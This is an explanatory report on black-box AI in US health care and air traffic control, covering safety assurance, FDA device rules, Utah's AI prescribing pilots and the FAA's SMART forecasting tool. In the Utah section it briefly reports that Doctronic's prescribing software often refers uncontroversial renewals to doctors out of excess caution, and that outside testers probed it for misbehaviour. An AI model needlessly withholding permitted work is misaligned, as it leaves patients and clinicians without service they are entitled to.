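# Black-box AI in civilian health care and air traffic control: what safety assurance requires, and where opaque systems are allowed

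## What do "black box" and "assurance" mean, and who approves software in each sector?

Black-box artificial intelligence (AI), also called opaque AI, is software whose outputs people can observe but whose process for producing them people cannot follow in usable terms. Most current examples are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculations whose numerical settings, called parameters, are set by training on large sets of examples. Safety assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It matters for opaque AI wherever a software error can injure or kill. US regulators have authorised well over a thousand AI-enabled medical devices, many of them neural networks, although people often name health care and air traffic control as fields that keep opaque AI out. In air traffic control, no learned system has the task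 of keeping aircraft apart.

### Three sources of opacity

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts Jenna Burrell's widely used list of three reasons people cannot see into a program: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Illiteracy matters less here, since a regulator can hire specialists. Safety engineers worry more about a source of opacity that Burrell's list does not separate out, which is behaviour that comes from data and that nobody wrote down as a requirement.

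Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a proprietary model from an outside company. People deciding whether to go outdoors could not check the calculation, however simple it may have been. Disclosing the calculation removes this kind of opacity, at least for those who receive the disclosure.

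Disclosing a neural network's contents does not make it less complex. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) point out in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that a doctor who obtained the full contents of a diagnostic network would find millions of weighted parameters tied to particular features of text or images. Nobody can hold that many in mind at once, so even an expert cannot tell from inspection why a given input led to a given output. They call this "inference opacity", a term they take from Anders Søgaard, and distinguish it from "training opacity", the inability to tell how the training data produced those parameters.

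In conventional software, an engineer states a requirement and a programmer writes code to meet it. An image classifier's behaviour comes from data instead. To make a network that recognises school buses, developers supply labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its errors on those photographs are small. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reproduces a well-known result in which a change too slight for the eye to notice led AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to label a school bus an ostrich. Engineers cannot trace that mistake to a violated requirement, because nobody wrote one describing what a school bus looks like.

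Complexity and learning from data usually occur together, but a system can have one without the other. A large hand-written program may be too big for any one person to understand, but its engineers can still check it piece by piece against written requirements. Some models learned from data are short enough to read.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compared it with a model of three if-then rules, which an algorithm had extracted from data and which used only age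 and the number of past crimes. The two were equally accurate. A judge can read the three rules in a few seconds and notice that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves it out too, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

A post-hoc explanation leaves the opaque model in place and uses a second method to account for its output afterwards. Saliency maps, for instance, colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result. LIME, which works with any type of model, highlights the influential features of a single input, and SHAP estimates how far each feature moved one prediction from the average.

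None of these explanations need match what the model computes. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple linear model that imitated COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Two models can agree on nearly every output and still compute it differently. Saliency maps also fall short because they locate the relevant pixels without showing what the network did with them. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph, one offered as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same.

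She concludes that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the original model itself, and that every explanation is therefore wrong somewhere. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods only approximate the model, but deny that this makes them worthless. They note that human experts also give reasons that do not match the mental process behind their judgments, and that others still rely on them. An approximate explanation may still help a doctor predict how changing the input would change the output.

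Much of this disagreement depends on who needs the explanation. An approximate explanation may help a clinician who has one patient and other evidence, although experiments on this have had mixed results. It is much less useful to a safety engineer. If it agrees with the model nine times in ten, the engineer still knows nothing about the tenth case, which could be the rare dangerous failure. Rudin's alternative is also limited, because her claim that simple models match complex ones is strongest for structured data, such as age or laboratory values, and much medical AI analyzes images. She grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision.

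### The vocabulary of assurance

Safety engineers start from harm and work back to its causes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s standard for device makers, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to a hazard. For example, if a program that marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays fails to mark a tumour, that failure is a hazard. The patient is in a hazardous situation once a doctor relies on the unmarked image, and the harm is a cancer that goes untreated for another year.

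Severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines severity with probability. That lets engineers put a very rare reactor meltdown and an everyday car crash on one scale. On the National Academies' definition a system is safe when its risk falls below the tolerable level, meaning the level society accepts in that setting, so "safe" never means free of risk. Who fixes the level varies. Under the ISO standard the manufacturer must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard contains no figures. Commercial aircraft have one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in dependable computing, derive it in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024): a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. (That figure applies to equipment on board. Ground systems for air traffic control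 have their own scheme of assurance levels, which tie the rigour of development to the harm a failure could cause.)

All of these judgments depend on the product's intended use, which is the use its maker describes in the specifications and instructions. For a medical device, this typically covers the condition, the patient population, the part of the body, the kind of user and the setting. Evidence that the X-ray program works on adults in a radiology department is weak evidence that it works on children in an ambulance. ISO also has makers consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses they did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour.

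Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. Suppose the specification has the program mark every spot wider than six millimetres. Verification establishes whether it does. Validation establishes whether six millimetres was a sensible choice. Bloomfield and Rushby break the work down further. Engineers first validate the requirements, by showing that a system which met them would be safe in its environment. Three verification tasks follow:

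- the specification must be correct and complete with respect to the requirements;
- the implementation must be correct and complete with respect to the specification;
- any part of the implementation that no requirement called for must do no unacceptable damage.

A learned component does not fit this scheme at the second task, because its developers have examples instead of a specification. The word "validation" also causes confusion, because machine-learning developers often use it for comparing candidate models before the final test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains in its glossary of AI terms that it avoids this usage because US regulations give the word a specific meaning.

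A safety case organizes the results into a structured argument. Its main claim might be that the X-ray program is acceptably safe for adult outpatients. Smaller claims support the main one, and each is supported by further claims or by evidence such as test results and design analyses. This structure lets critics find and challenge weak steps in the argument.

The system includes its users, who may show automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions. The FDA guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which the user follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user fails to act because no prompt appeared. An error of omission occurs, for example, when a radiologist misses a tumour that the program did not mark.

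### Who decides

Four parties share the decisions in health care. The FDA regulates medical devices, which under US law can be software alone, and authorises the riskier ones before sale. Some clinical decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends decisions about a patient's care, does not legally count as a device. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, reduces the risks, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and monitors the device after sale. The hospital chooses, installs and maintains the device. It can also become the manufacturer without intending to, because the ISO standard's definition includes any organisation that modifies a device or changes its intended use and then offers it under its own name. The clinician decides whether to use the device on a particular patient. The standard does not cover that decision, because some such choices need a qualified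 practitioner who knows the patient's state of health, or the patient's own opinion.

Aviation authorities regulate air traffic control. They include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which works alongside national authorities. An air navigation service provider runs the control centres and towers, buys or builds their software, and has to show that changes to its system are acceptably safe. NATS in the United Kingdom and DFS in Germany are providers separate from their regulators, whereas the FAA itself runs most American air traffic control and oversees that work through a different office. Licensed controllers, who are qualified for particular kinds of work, give pilots their instructions. A medical device maker has to justify a product that thousands of hospitals may use, while a service provider has to justify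 a change to one operation with its own airspace, procedures and staff.

Air traffic control is part of air traffic management. Controllers maintain separation, the required distance or time between aircraft. In cruising flight under radar, this is typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Air traffic management also includes designing airspace and planning traffic flows, so an AI system used in it may have nothing to do with separation. For example, a program might forecast the next day's congestion, and a bad forecast would cause delays and extra workload well before it brought two aircraft close together.

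Whether software advises or acts matters just as much. The FDA glossary places assistive and autonomous AI on a spectrum. A product that shows a radiologist where an abnormality might be is near the assistive end, and one that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports with no radiologist involved is near the autonomous end. In a control centre, the equivalents would be a display that suggests a new heading to the controller and a system that transmits the heading straight to the aircraft. According to the FDA guidance, automation bias grows in urgent situations because the user has too little time to weigh other information. Advice that reaches a controller seconds before a conflict could therefore work much like a command.

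### Two grounds for trust

Someone approving a system can rely on knowledge of how it works or on measurements of how it performs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe traditional assurance as requiring near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Some philosophers defend relying on measured performance. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports a view that nobody needs to understand how a black box works inside to establish that it is reliable, and Hatherley and colleagues add that information about reliability can help clinicians justify accepting or overriding an output.

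Whether testing can show that a system is reliable enough depends on how rare its failures must be. About 1,800 representative test images are enough to estimate a 5 percent error rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, and a hospital can collect that many. Very low failure rates take far longer to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failure is only about one in two. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take around a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, and a thousand copies running side by side would still need more than a century.

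The same number of test hours can support a longer forecast when engineers understand the design. If they have good reason to be 95 percent confident that it contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure support a forecast of roughly ten times *n* more hours without failure. But they must first establish that confidence through the traditional work of requirements, specification and verification, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not justify it.

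## Is black-box AI really kept out of health care and air traffic control?

Opaque AI is common in American health care, especially in software that reads medical images. Air traffic control comes closer to keeping it out, although in September 2026 the FAA began using AI forecasts to plan traffic around Washington.

### The FDA's list

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 of them up to 5 December 2025, and Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 in September 2026. Mesko dates only 181 authorisations to 2026. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company release about a journal article by its founder, Pouyan Golshani, gives a total of 1,430 at the end of December 2025. Lunde's lower figure probably leaves out devices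 that the FDA had authorised but not yet listed. Authorisations have grown quickly, from fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014 to 264 a year between 2023 and 2025.

Radiology accounts for 1,230 of Mesko's 1,614 devices, or 76 percent, followed by cardiovascular devices with 154 and neurology with 76. Golshani, a radiologist, points out that radiology already had digital images, common file formats and systems for sending scans to the person who reads them, so developers could add their software to what was already there. His study counted authorisations and did not test that explanation.

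The FDA cleared nearly all the devices (1,553) through its 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the most demanding route. Authorisation is also weak evidence that a device benefits patients, since Lunde found only three devices with studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

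The FDA does not sort its list of AI-enabled devices by type of model, so the list does not show how many are black boxes. Public records for 1,016 of the devices often lack the detail needed to sort them. About 56 percent of the records mention machine learning, deep learning or convolutional neural networks, the usual kind of network for images. Another 29 percent use only general AI terms, and 16 percent give no technical detail about the AI. Some of the 1,016 devices may use interpretable models, but neural networks dominate image analysis and the list includes 1,230 radiology devices, so many hundreds are almost certainly opaque.

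Mesko reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI (opaque models that produce text or images) or a large language model (the kind of network behind chatbots).

Some of the authorised software works under time pressure or outside a clinic. According to a BioSpace article paid for by the research contractor ICON, the FDA in 2025 authorised TriVerity, a blood test for emergency patients with suspected sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The test's algorithm uses the activity of certain immune genes to estimate whether a patient has a bacterial infection, a viral one or neither. Smartwatches from Apple, Samsung and Fitbit screen wearers for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

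The FDA has also let software reach a finding without a clinician reading the image. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and either refers the patient to a specialist or schedules another screening. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, now proposes to pay for this type of software separately. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's briefing *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the proposal would move 21 billing codes to a new payment track in 2027, including codes for retinal screening, electrocardiogram interpretation and the prediction of fracture risk from CT scans.

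### Software outside the list

The FDA describes its list as incomplete, and the list excludes software that does not legally count as a device. That software includes many tools for writing clinical notes and some decision-support tools. US law exempts decision-support tools only if they meet certain conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice.

Chatbots can become widely used without device review. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had authorised no chatbots, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, published in July 2026. Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors, said in its application to Utah that its system had handled more than 14 million chats since September 2023 and served tens of thousands of people a day. Its executives regard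 the chatbot as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

The FDA has not settled what evidence it would want for such a product. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that sketches a "competency assessment" inspired by physician training (FDA, 2026). The maker would first test a generative AI device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that scrutiny might rise with a device's clinical significance and autonomy, and stresses that the FDA's paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The agency took comments until 19 October.

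### Utah's prescribing pilots

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah has gone furthest in relaxing that rule for software. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with the state's licensing division to waive specific state rules for one product from one company. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

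Doctronic signed the first agreement for prescriptions. It covers renewals only. The company opened the service in January 2026 with a list of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), a renewal goes through these steps:

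1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, a clinician takes over.
3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
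4. The software either approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.
5. The pharmacist receives the renewal with a label showing that it came from an AI system, and can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

In the first phase of the pilot, a physician approves every renewal by Doctronic's system before it goes to a pharmacy. The commentary on the pilot calls the system autonomous, which describes the plan more accurately than what has happened so far. The original agreement would have ended the first phase after 250 patients. Utah later tightened that rule, and according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions and the office must approve the change. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026. The agreement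 ran until October 2026, and the office says it must decide whether to continue it.

The evidence so far is thin. About three months after launch, the office wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* status report that it knew of no serious safety incidents. That is weak evidence about the software, because a physician was there to catch errors before they reached the patient. Disagreements between the software and the physician are more informative. Doctronic itself rated the ones it reported as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

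Even if 250 first-phase renewals in a group contained no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That might be tolerable for a skin cream, but Doctronic's list includes blood thinners. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, notes that these become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

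Smith and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 board members asked the state to halt it. Officials refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) cited the physician review of every renewal. Officials later removed two drugs from the pilot: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, thinks the software has erred towards caution and often sends uncontroversial cases to doctors. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, says Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch. Doctronic instead had a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of them, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an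 old prescription has become unsafe.

Doctronic promised to log every decision point and described this as full traceability of the clinical reasoning. An auditor could use such a log to see what the patient answered and where the software stopped or continued, but not how a neural network got from those answers to an approval. The conditions for relaxing review depend on measured performance and the office's approval, and don't require anyone to show how the model works.

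On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots, one of which allows an app to issue first prescriptions as well as renewals. Nolla Health's app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face and prescribes one or more of eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the app sends them. They review those for the next 400 patients weekly, after they are sent, and then check at least 10 percent once a month. Holland & Knight report that, to advance, the app must agree with the reviewing physician at least 95 percent of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition that rules out the drug. The other two pilots cover renewals by August AI and pelvic floor exercise plans by Expect Fitness.

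In all these pilots, the state has waived only its own enforcement of certain professional rules. Patients can still sue, federal law still applies, and a licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, including those no physician has read in advance.

### SMART

On 21 September 2026 the FAA started limited use of an AI system called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), beginning with the three large airports that serve Washington (Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington). Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company whose earlier software helps dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers plan flights, built SMART. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) put the contract, which covers more than the AI, at $875 million over 12 years. The US Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) announcement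 describes SMART as an enhancement within a larger system for managing traffic flows, which replaces decades-old software at the FAA's national Command Center.

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, as FedScoop reported in *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. It forecasts where traffic will exceed the capacity of an airport or a stretch of airspace and recommends other routes or departure times. If storms were likely to close a busy route in the late afternoon, for example, it might recommend earlier departures for some flights and detours for others. The forecasts cover the coming hours, days and weeks, and officials hope to extend them to six months. According to the aviation magazine FLYING, the FAA planned to begin with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, where most traffic is cruising.

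The FAA writes in its *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* fact sheet that the system identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". These are mostly flights competing for the same limited capacity, which the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, calls scheduling conflicts. The phrase is easy to misread because controllers use "conflict" to mean two aircraft on course to come too close.

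Traffic managers act on the advice. They balance demand against capacity across a region or the whole country, while controllers keep individual aircraft apart. FAA staff and local leaders at control facilities are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone carries it out. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, told NPR that "the machine never makes a decision", in an interview that KUNR published as *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* The advice does affect flights, however. Bedford said on launch day that the FAA was already making "subtle trajectory changes".

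Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National, accused the FAA of using his constituents as "guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". By early October, a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his concerns (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, told NPR that it had taken no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation and so could not speak to its effect on controllers (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

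Beyer's complaint would apply more to a system that separates aircraft than to one that plans schedules. The FAA relies on human review to catch bad forecasts before they add to controllers' workload. Managers with hours to spare can compare a suggestion with the weather forecast and the schedule, but they cannot redo the calculation behind a prediction that draws on 200 sources, so they need to know how often such predictions are right. The FAA's fact sheet gives no accuracy figures and does not identify the type of model, so outsiders cannot judge how opaque SMART is or how much its users should trust it.

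Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that a human will always manage American airspace. A week earlier, he had promised "a slow roll into the airspace" and distinguished the FAA's tools from the general-purpose models that have caused wider alarm, according to Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*.

### Why some uses are missing

Where opaque AI is absent, the reason may be a law, a lack of acceptable evidence, or a decision by the people in charge not to use it. Each reason would need a different remedy.

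The laws on prescribing impose a ban, but it applies whether or not a system is opaque. In Utah, a program of three rules that any doctor could read would need the same waiver as Doctronic's chatbot. Some states also restrict AI therapy chatbots. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes a complaint that Pennsylvania's medical board filed in May 2026 as the first action of its kind.

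Generative AI devices face no comparable ban. Makers can apply for authorisation, but the FDA has yet to authorise one and is still working out what evidence would be sufficient. Lack of evidence is also the main obstacle to learned systems that keep aircraft separated, since nobody has yet shown that the experimental AI controllers under study are safe enough for live traffic.

Duffy's promise about human control is an institutional choice. A later secretary could quickly drop it, but the FAA would still lack the evidence to put a learned system in charge. Utah's office has likewise chosen to keep controlled substances and emergency care out of its pilots. It says that it excludes nothing permanently and requires more evidence for riskier uses.

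The table shows the position in the United States in late 2026.

| Task | Health care | Air traffic management | Main reason for any limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background analysis | Used, for example in software that drafts clinical notes, often without device review | Used around Washington: SMART forecasts demand, capacity and weather effects (model type undisclosed) | Institutional choice: the FAA is expanding SMART gradually |
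| Advice with time to check | Used widely, mostly in radiology; no authorised device uses generative AI | Restricted: SMART suggests routes and departure times, and staff review them | Unsettled evidence requirements for generative AI; institutional choice for SMART |
| Urgent alert | Used for some tasks, such as triage of suspected sepsis | Absent: conventional software warns controllers when aircraft may come too close | Unmet evidence requirements in air traffic control |
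| Automatic action | Restricted: software can screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image; AI prescribing is confined to pilots such as Utah's | Absent: controllers issue the instructions that keep aircraft apart | Legal ban on unlicensed prescribing; unmet evidence requirements and institutional choice in air traffic control |

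## When may clinical software advise a doctor without the regulator's approval?

Software can advise a doctor without the FDA's authorisation if the law does not count it as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, set the test by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The test has four criteria, and the last bears directly on opacity because it requires that a doctor be able to review the basis for the software's advice.

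### The four criteria

A software function falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four criteria:

1. **Images and signals.** Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an instrument that tests samples such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. **Medical information.** Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results, or clinical guidelines.
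3. **Recommendations.** Its maker intends it to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. **Independent review.** Its maker intends professionals to be able to review the basis for the recommendations themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

In its guidance of 29 January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets each criterion. The guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it risks selling an unauthorised device.

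The image-reading networks that dominate the FDA's list of AI devices fail the criterion on images and signals, whatever their makers disclose. The criterion applies regardless of opacity, so a hand-written program that measures the width of a nodule on a CT scan fails too. It also covers patterns, which include repeated measurements such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. A single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information instead, though the FDA recognises a continuum between the two.

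Medical information is roughly what clinicians would tell each other in conversation about a patient, and material the profession already accepts, such as peer-reviewed studies. A radiologist's written report qualifies, but the scan does not.

The criterion on recommendations covers only advice to professionals. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, so a chatbot that recommends treatments to the public cannot use this exemption even if its workings are fully open. The FDA also expects the software to leave the decision to the professional. A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation meets the criterion because the doctor still chooses the treatment.

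### What the doctor must be able to review

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that makers provide the following, in the software or its labelling:

- the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language summary of the method, which might be an expert panel, statistical modelling or "AI/ML techniques";
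- a description of the data behind the tool, so that doctors can judge whether it represents their own patients and whether the developers kept development and validation data separate;
- the results of clinical validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom performance varied widely or nobody tested it;
- with each recommendation, the relevant facts about the patient and what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

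The FDA wants this background even if the software is proprietary or complex, so a company cannot keep the exemption by claiming trade secrecy. The agency also warns makers against giving doctors too much information, and says some makers may have to run usability tests. A maker can take a different approach if doctors can still review the basis for the software's advice themselves.

Two of the FDA's examples show that the need for approval can depend on what a tool shows the doctor. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank drugs for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool does not need approval because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression tool needs it because it leaves out the full reports and does not show which studies match. The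 FDA's description does not suggest that the depression tool ranks drugs less accurately.

The FDA's clearest case against an opaque tool concerns mammography. The software reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for the doctor after the annual screening. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and give a summary of its performance, based on the cancers that later tests found. They also state its purpose, users, patients and outputs, and the doctor has time to think. The FDA still classes it as a device, for three reasons:

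- The doctor cannot tell which information the software takes from the record or the radiologist's report.
- The doctor has no details about whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were spread across sites, breast density and ethnicity, and so cannot judge whether the results apply to other patients.
- The doctor cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendations.

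Training on a very large dataset does not make up for these gaps. The company could close the first two by publishing what it already knows. The third is harder to close if the algorithm is a neural network, because the company itself may not know which variables mattered for a given patient.

### Why urgent uses fail

An alarm for sepsis fails the independent-review criterion even if its maker discloses everything. The FDA's reason is that a professional with a critical, time-sensitive decision to make is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Automation bias, which urgency makes worse, adds to the problem. (The alarm also fails the recommendations criterion, because it gives a specific diagnostic output instead of options.)

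The alarm would still be a device even if it used only three rules that any nurse could recite, because there would be no time to compare them with the rest of the patient's record. The FDA likewise treats as a device a stroke tool that uses a radiologist's reported findings to indicate whether a patient should move to a major stroke centre, although the tool doesn't analyse the scan itself.

The FDA does not say how many hours make a decision urgent. Its closest example of a boundary is a cardiovascular risk score, which predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood marker of strain on the heart. The FDA does not enforce device rules against the score when it predicts future events in general, but a version with the same functions that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a device under full oversight. The FDA may also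 decline to enforce the rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it does enforce them against software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate treatment.

The table takes a heart-risk tool through seven versions. The first four follow the FDA's own examples and the rest apply its criteria.

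| Version of the tool | Criterion that decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lists cholesterol-lowering drugs for the doctor to consider, and explains the basis | Meets all four | Not a device |
| Gives the doctor one score for the risk of future events | Recommendations: a single output | Device in law, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the score | Medical information; images and signals | Device |
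| Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Independent review: too little time | Device |
| Calculates the score from the raw trace of an electrocardiogram | Images and signals | Device |
| Sends the score to the patient and not to a doctor | Recommendations: wrong user | Device |
| Does not disclose which inputs it used | Independent review: missing information | Device |

### What happens to software that fails

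Software that fails the test can still be sold as a medical device. Its maker must then follow the device rules, which often require giving the FDA evidence before sale. Hundreds of image-reading networks reached hospitals this way. The law therefore accepts either a doctor's review of each piece of advice or the regulator's review of the product.

This arrangement gives companies a reason to disclose their software's inputs, data and method, because doing so lets them avoid the cost and delay of authorisation. They can still sell opaque software if they satisfy the FDA. The weakness is that companies normally judge for themselves whether their products meet the criteria. Exempt software needs no application, so the FDA may learn of a mistake only after hospitals have installed the product. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring exempt software back under review by issuing an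 order, after a period for public comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The 2026 loosening for single recommendations

Until January 2026, the FDA expected exempt software to offer more than one option. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics said this forced developers to add artificial choices where clinical guidelines pointed to one best path. In a revision issued on 6 January, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Regulators call this enforcement discretion. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics, and software that directs a patient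 with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a surgeon.

Such software is still legally a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support CDS Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA changed only how it enforces the statute and kept its interpretation, which many people believe went beyond what Congress intended. Companies therefore rely on a promise in a non-binding document, which later officials could withdraw without Congress's approval.

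Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and Covington adds that the agency does not tell developers how to decide when a single recommendation qualifies. In one of the FDA's examples, a diagnostic tool may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The software has to make that judgment before the doctor sees anything, so a doctor who sees only "pneumonia" cannot tell whether the software had good grounds to reject a blood clot in the lung or missed it.

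Defenders of the change reasonably argue that adding two implausible options to satisfy a regulator gives the doctor no real choice and may hide the best option. The change also keeps the independent-review criterion, so a tool that gives a single recommendation must still disclose its inputs, data and validation results. That disclosure is more important when there is only one suggestion, because the doctor has less to compare it with.

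### Can a neural network pass?

The question matters mainly for networks that work from written records and laboratory results, because the criterion on images and signals already excludes networks that analyse those. Most of the information the FDA asks for describes the tool as a whole, and a neural network's developers can supply it. For example, they can explain in plain language that they trained the network on 80,000 records from 12 hospitals, list its inputs and publish its error rates for each group of patients. The FDA names AI techniques among the methods a maker might summarise, so it evidently did not mean to exclude them.

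None of this explains to a doctor why the network recommended one drug over another for a particular patient. The FDA writes that it will help the professional to "clearly understand how the logic was applied for the patient". It suggests matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline, or comparing the patient with a reference database. It also faulted the mammography tool for not showing the key variables. A network's developers could only estimate afterwards which variables were key, and the FDA does not say whether an estimate is good enough.

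Whether a neural network can advise a doctor without the FDA's approval depends on what "the basis" for a recommendation means. A well-documented network can qualify if the basis is the evidence behind the tool. If the basis is how the software got from this patient's facts to this recommendation, a network can qualify only if an approximate explanation counts. The FDA's guidance leans towards the first reading, since it treats patient-specific logic as something that helps the doctor and lets makers use other approaches. The statute's stated aim supports the second, because doctors are not supposed to rely primarily on the software. A doctor who accepts a puzzling recommendation only because the network is usually right is relying on the software, even if she has read its validation studies.

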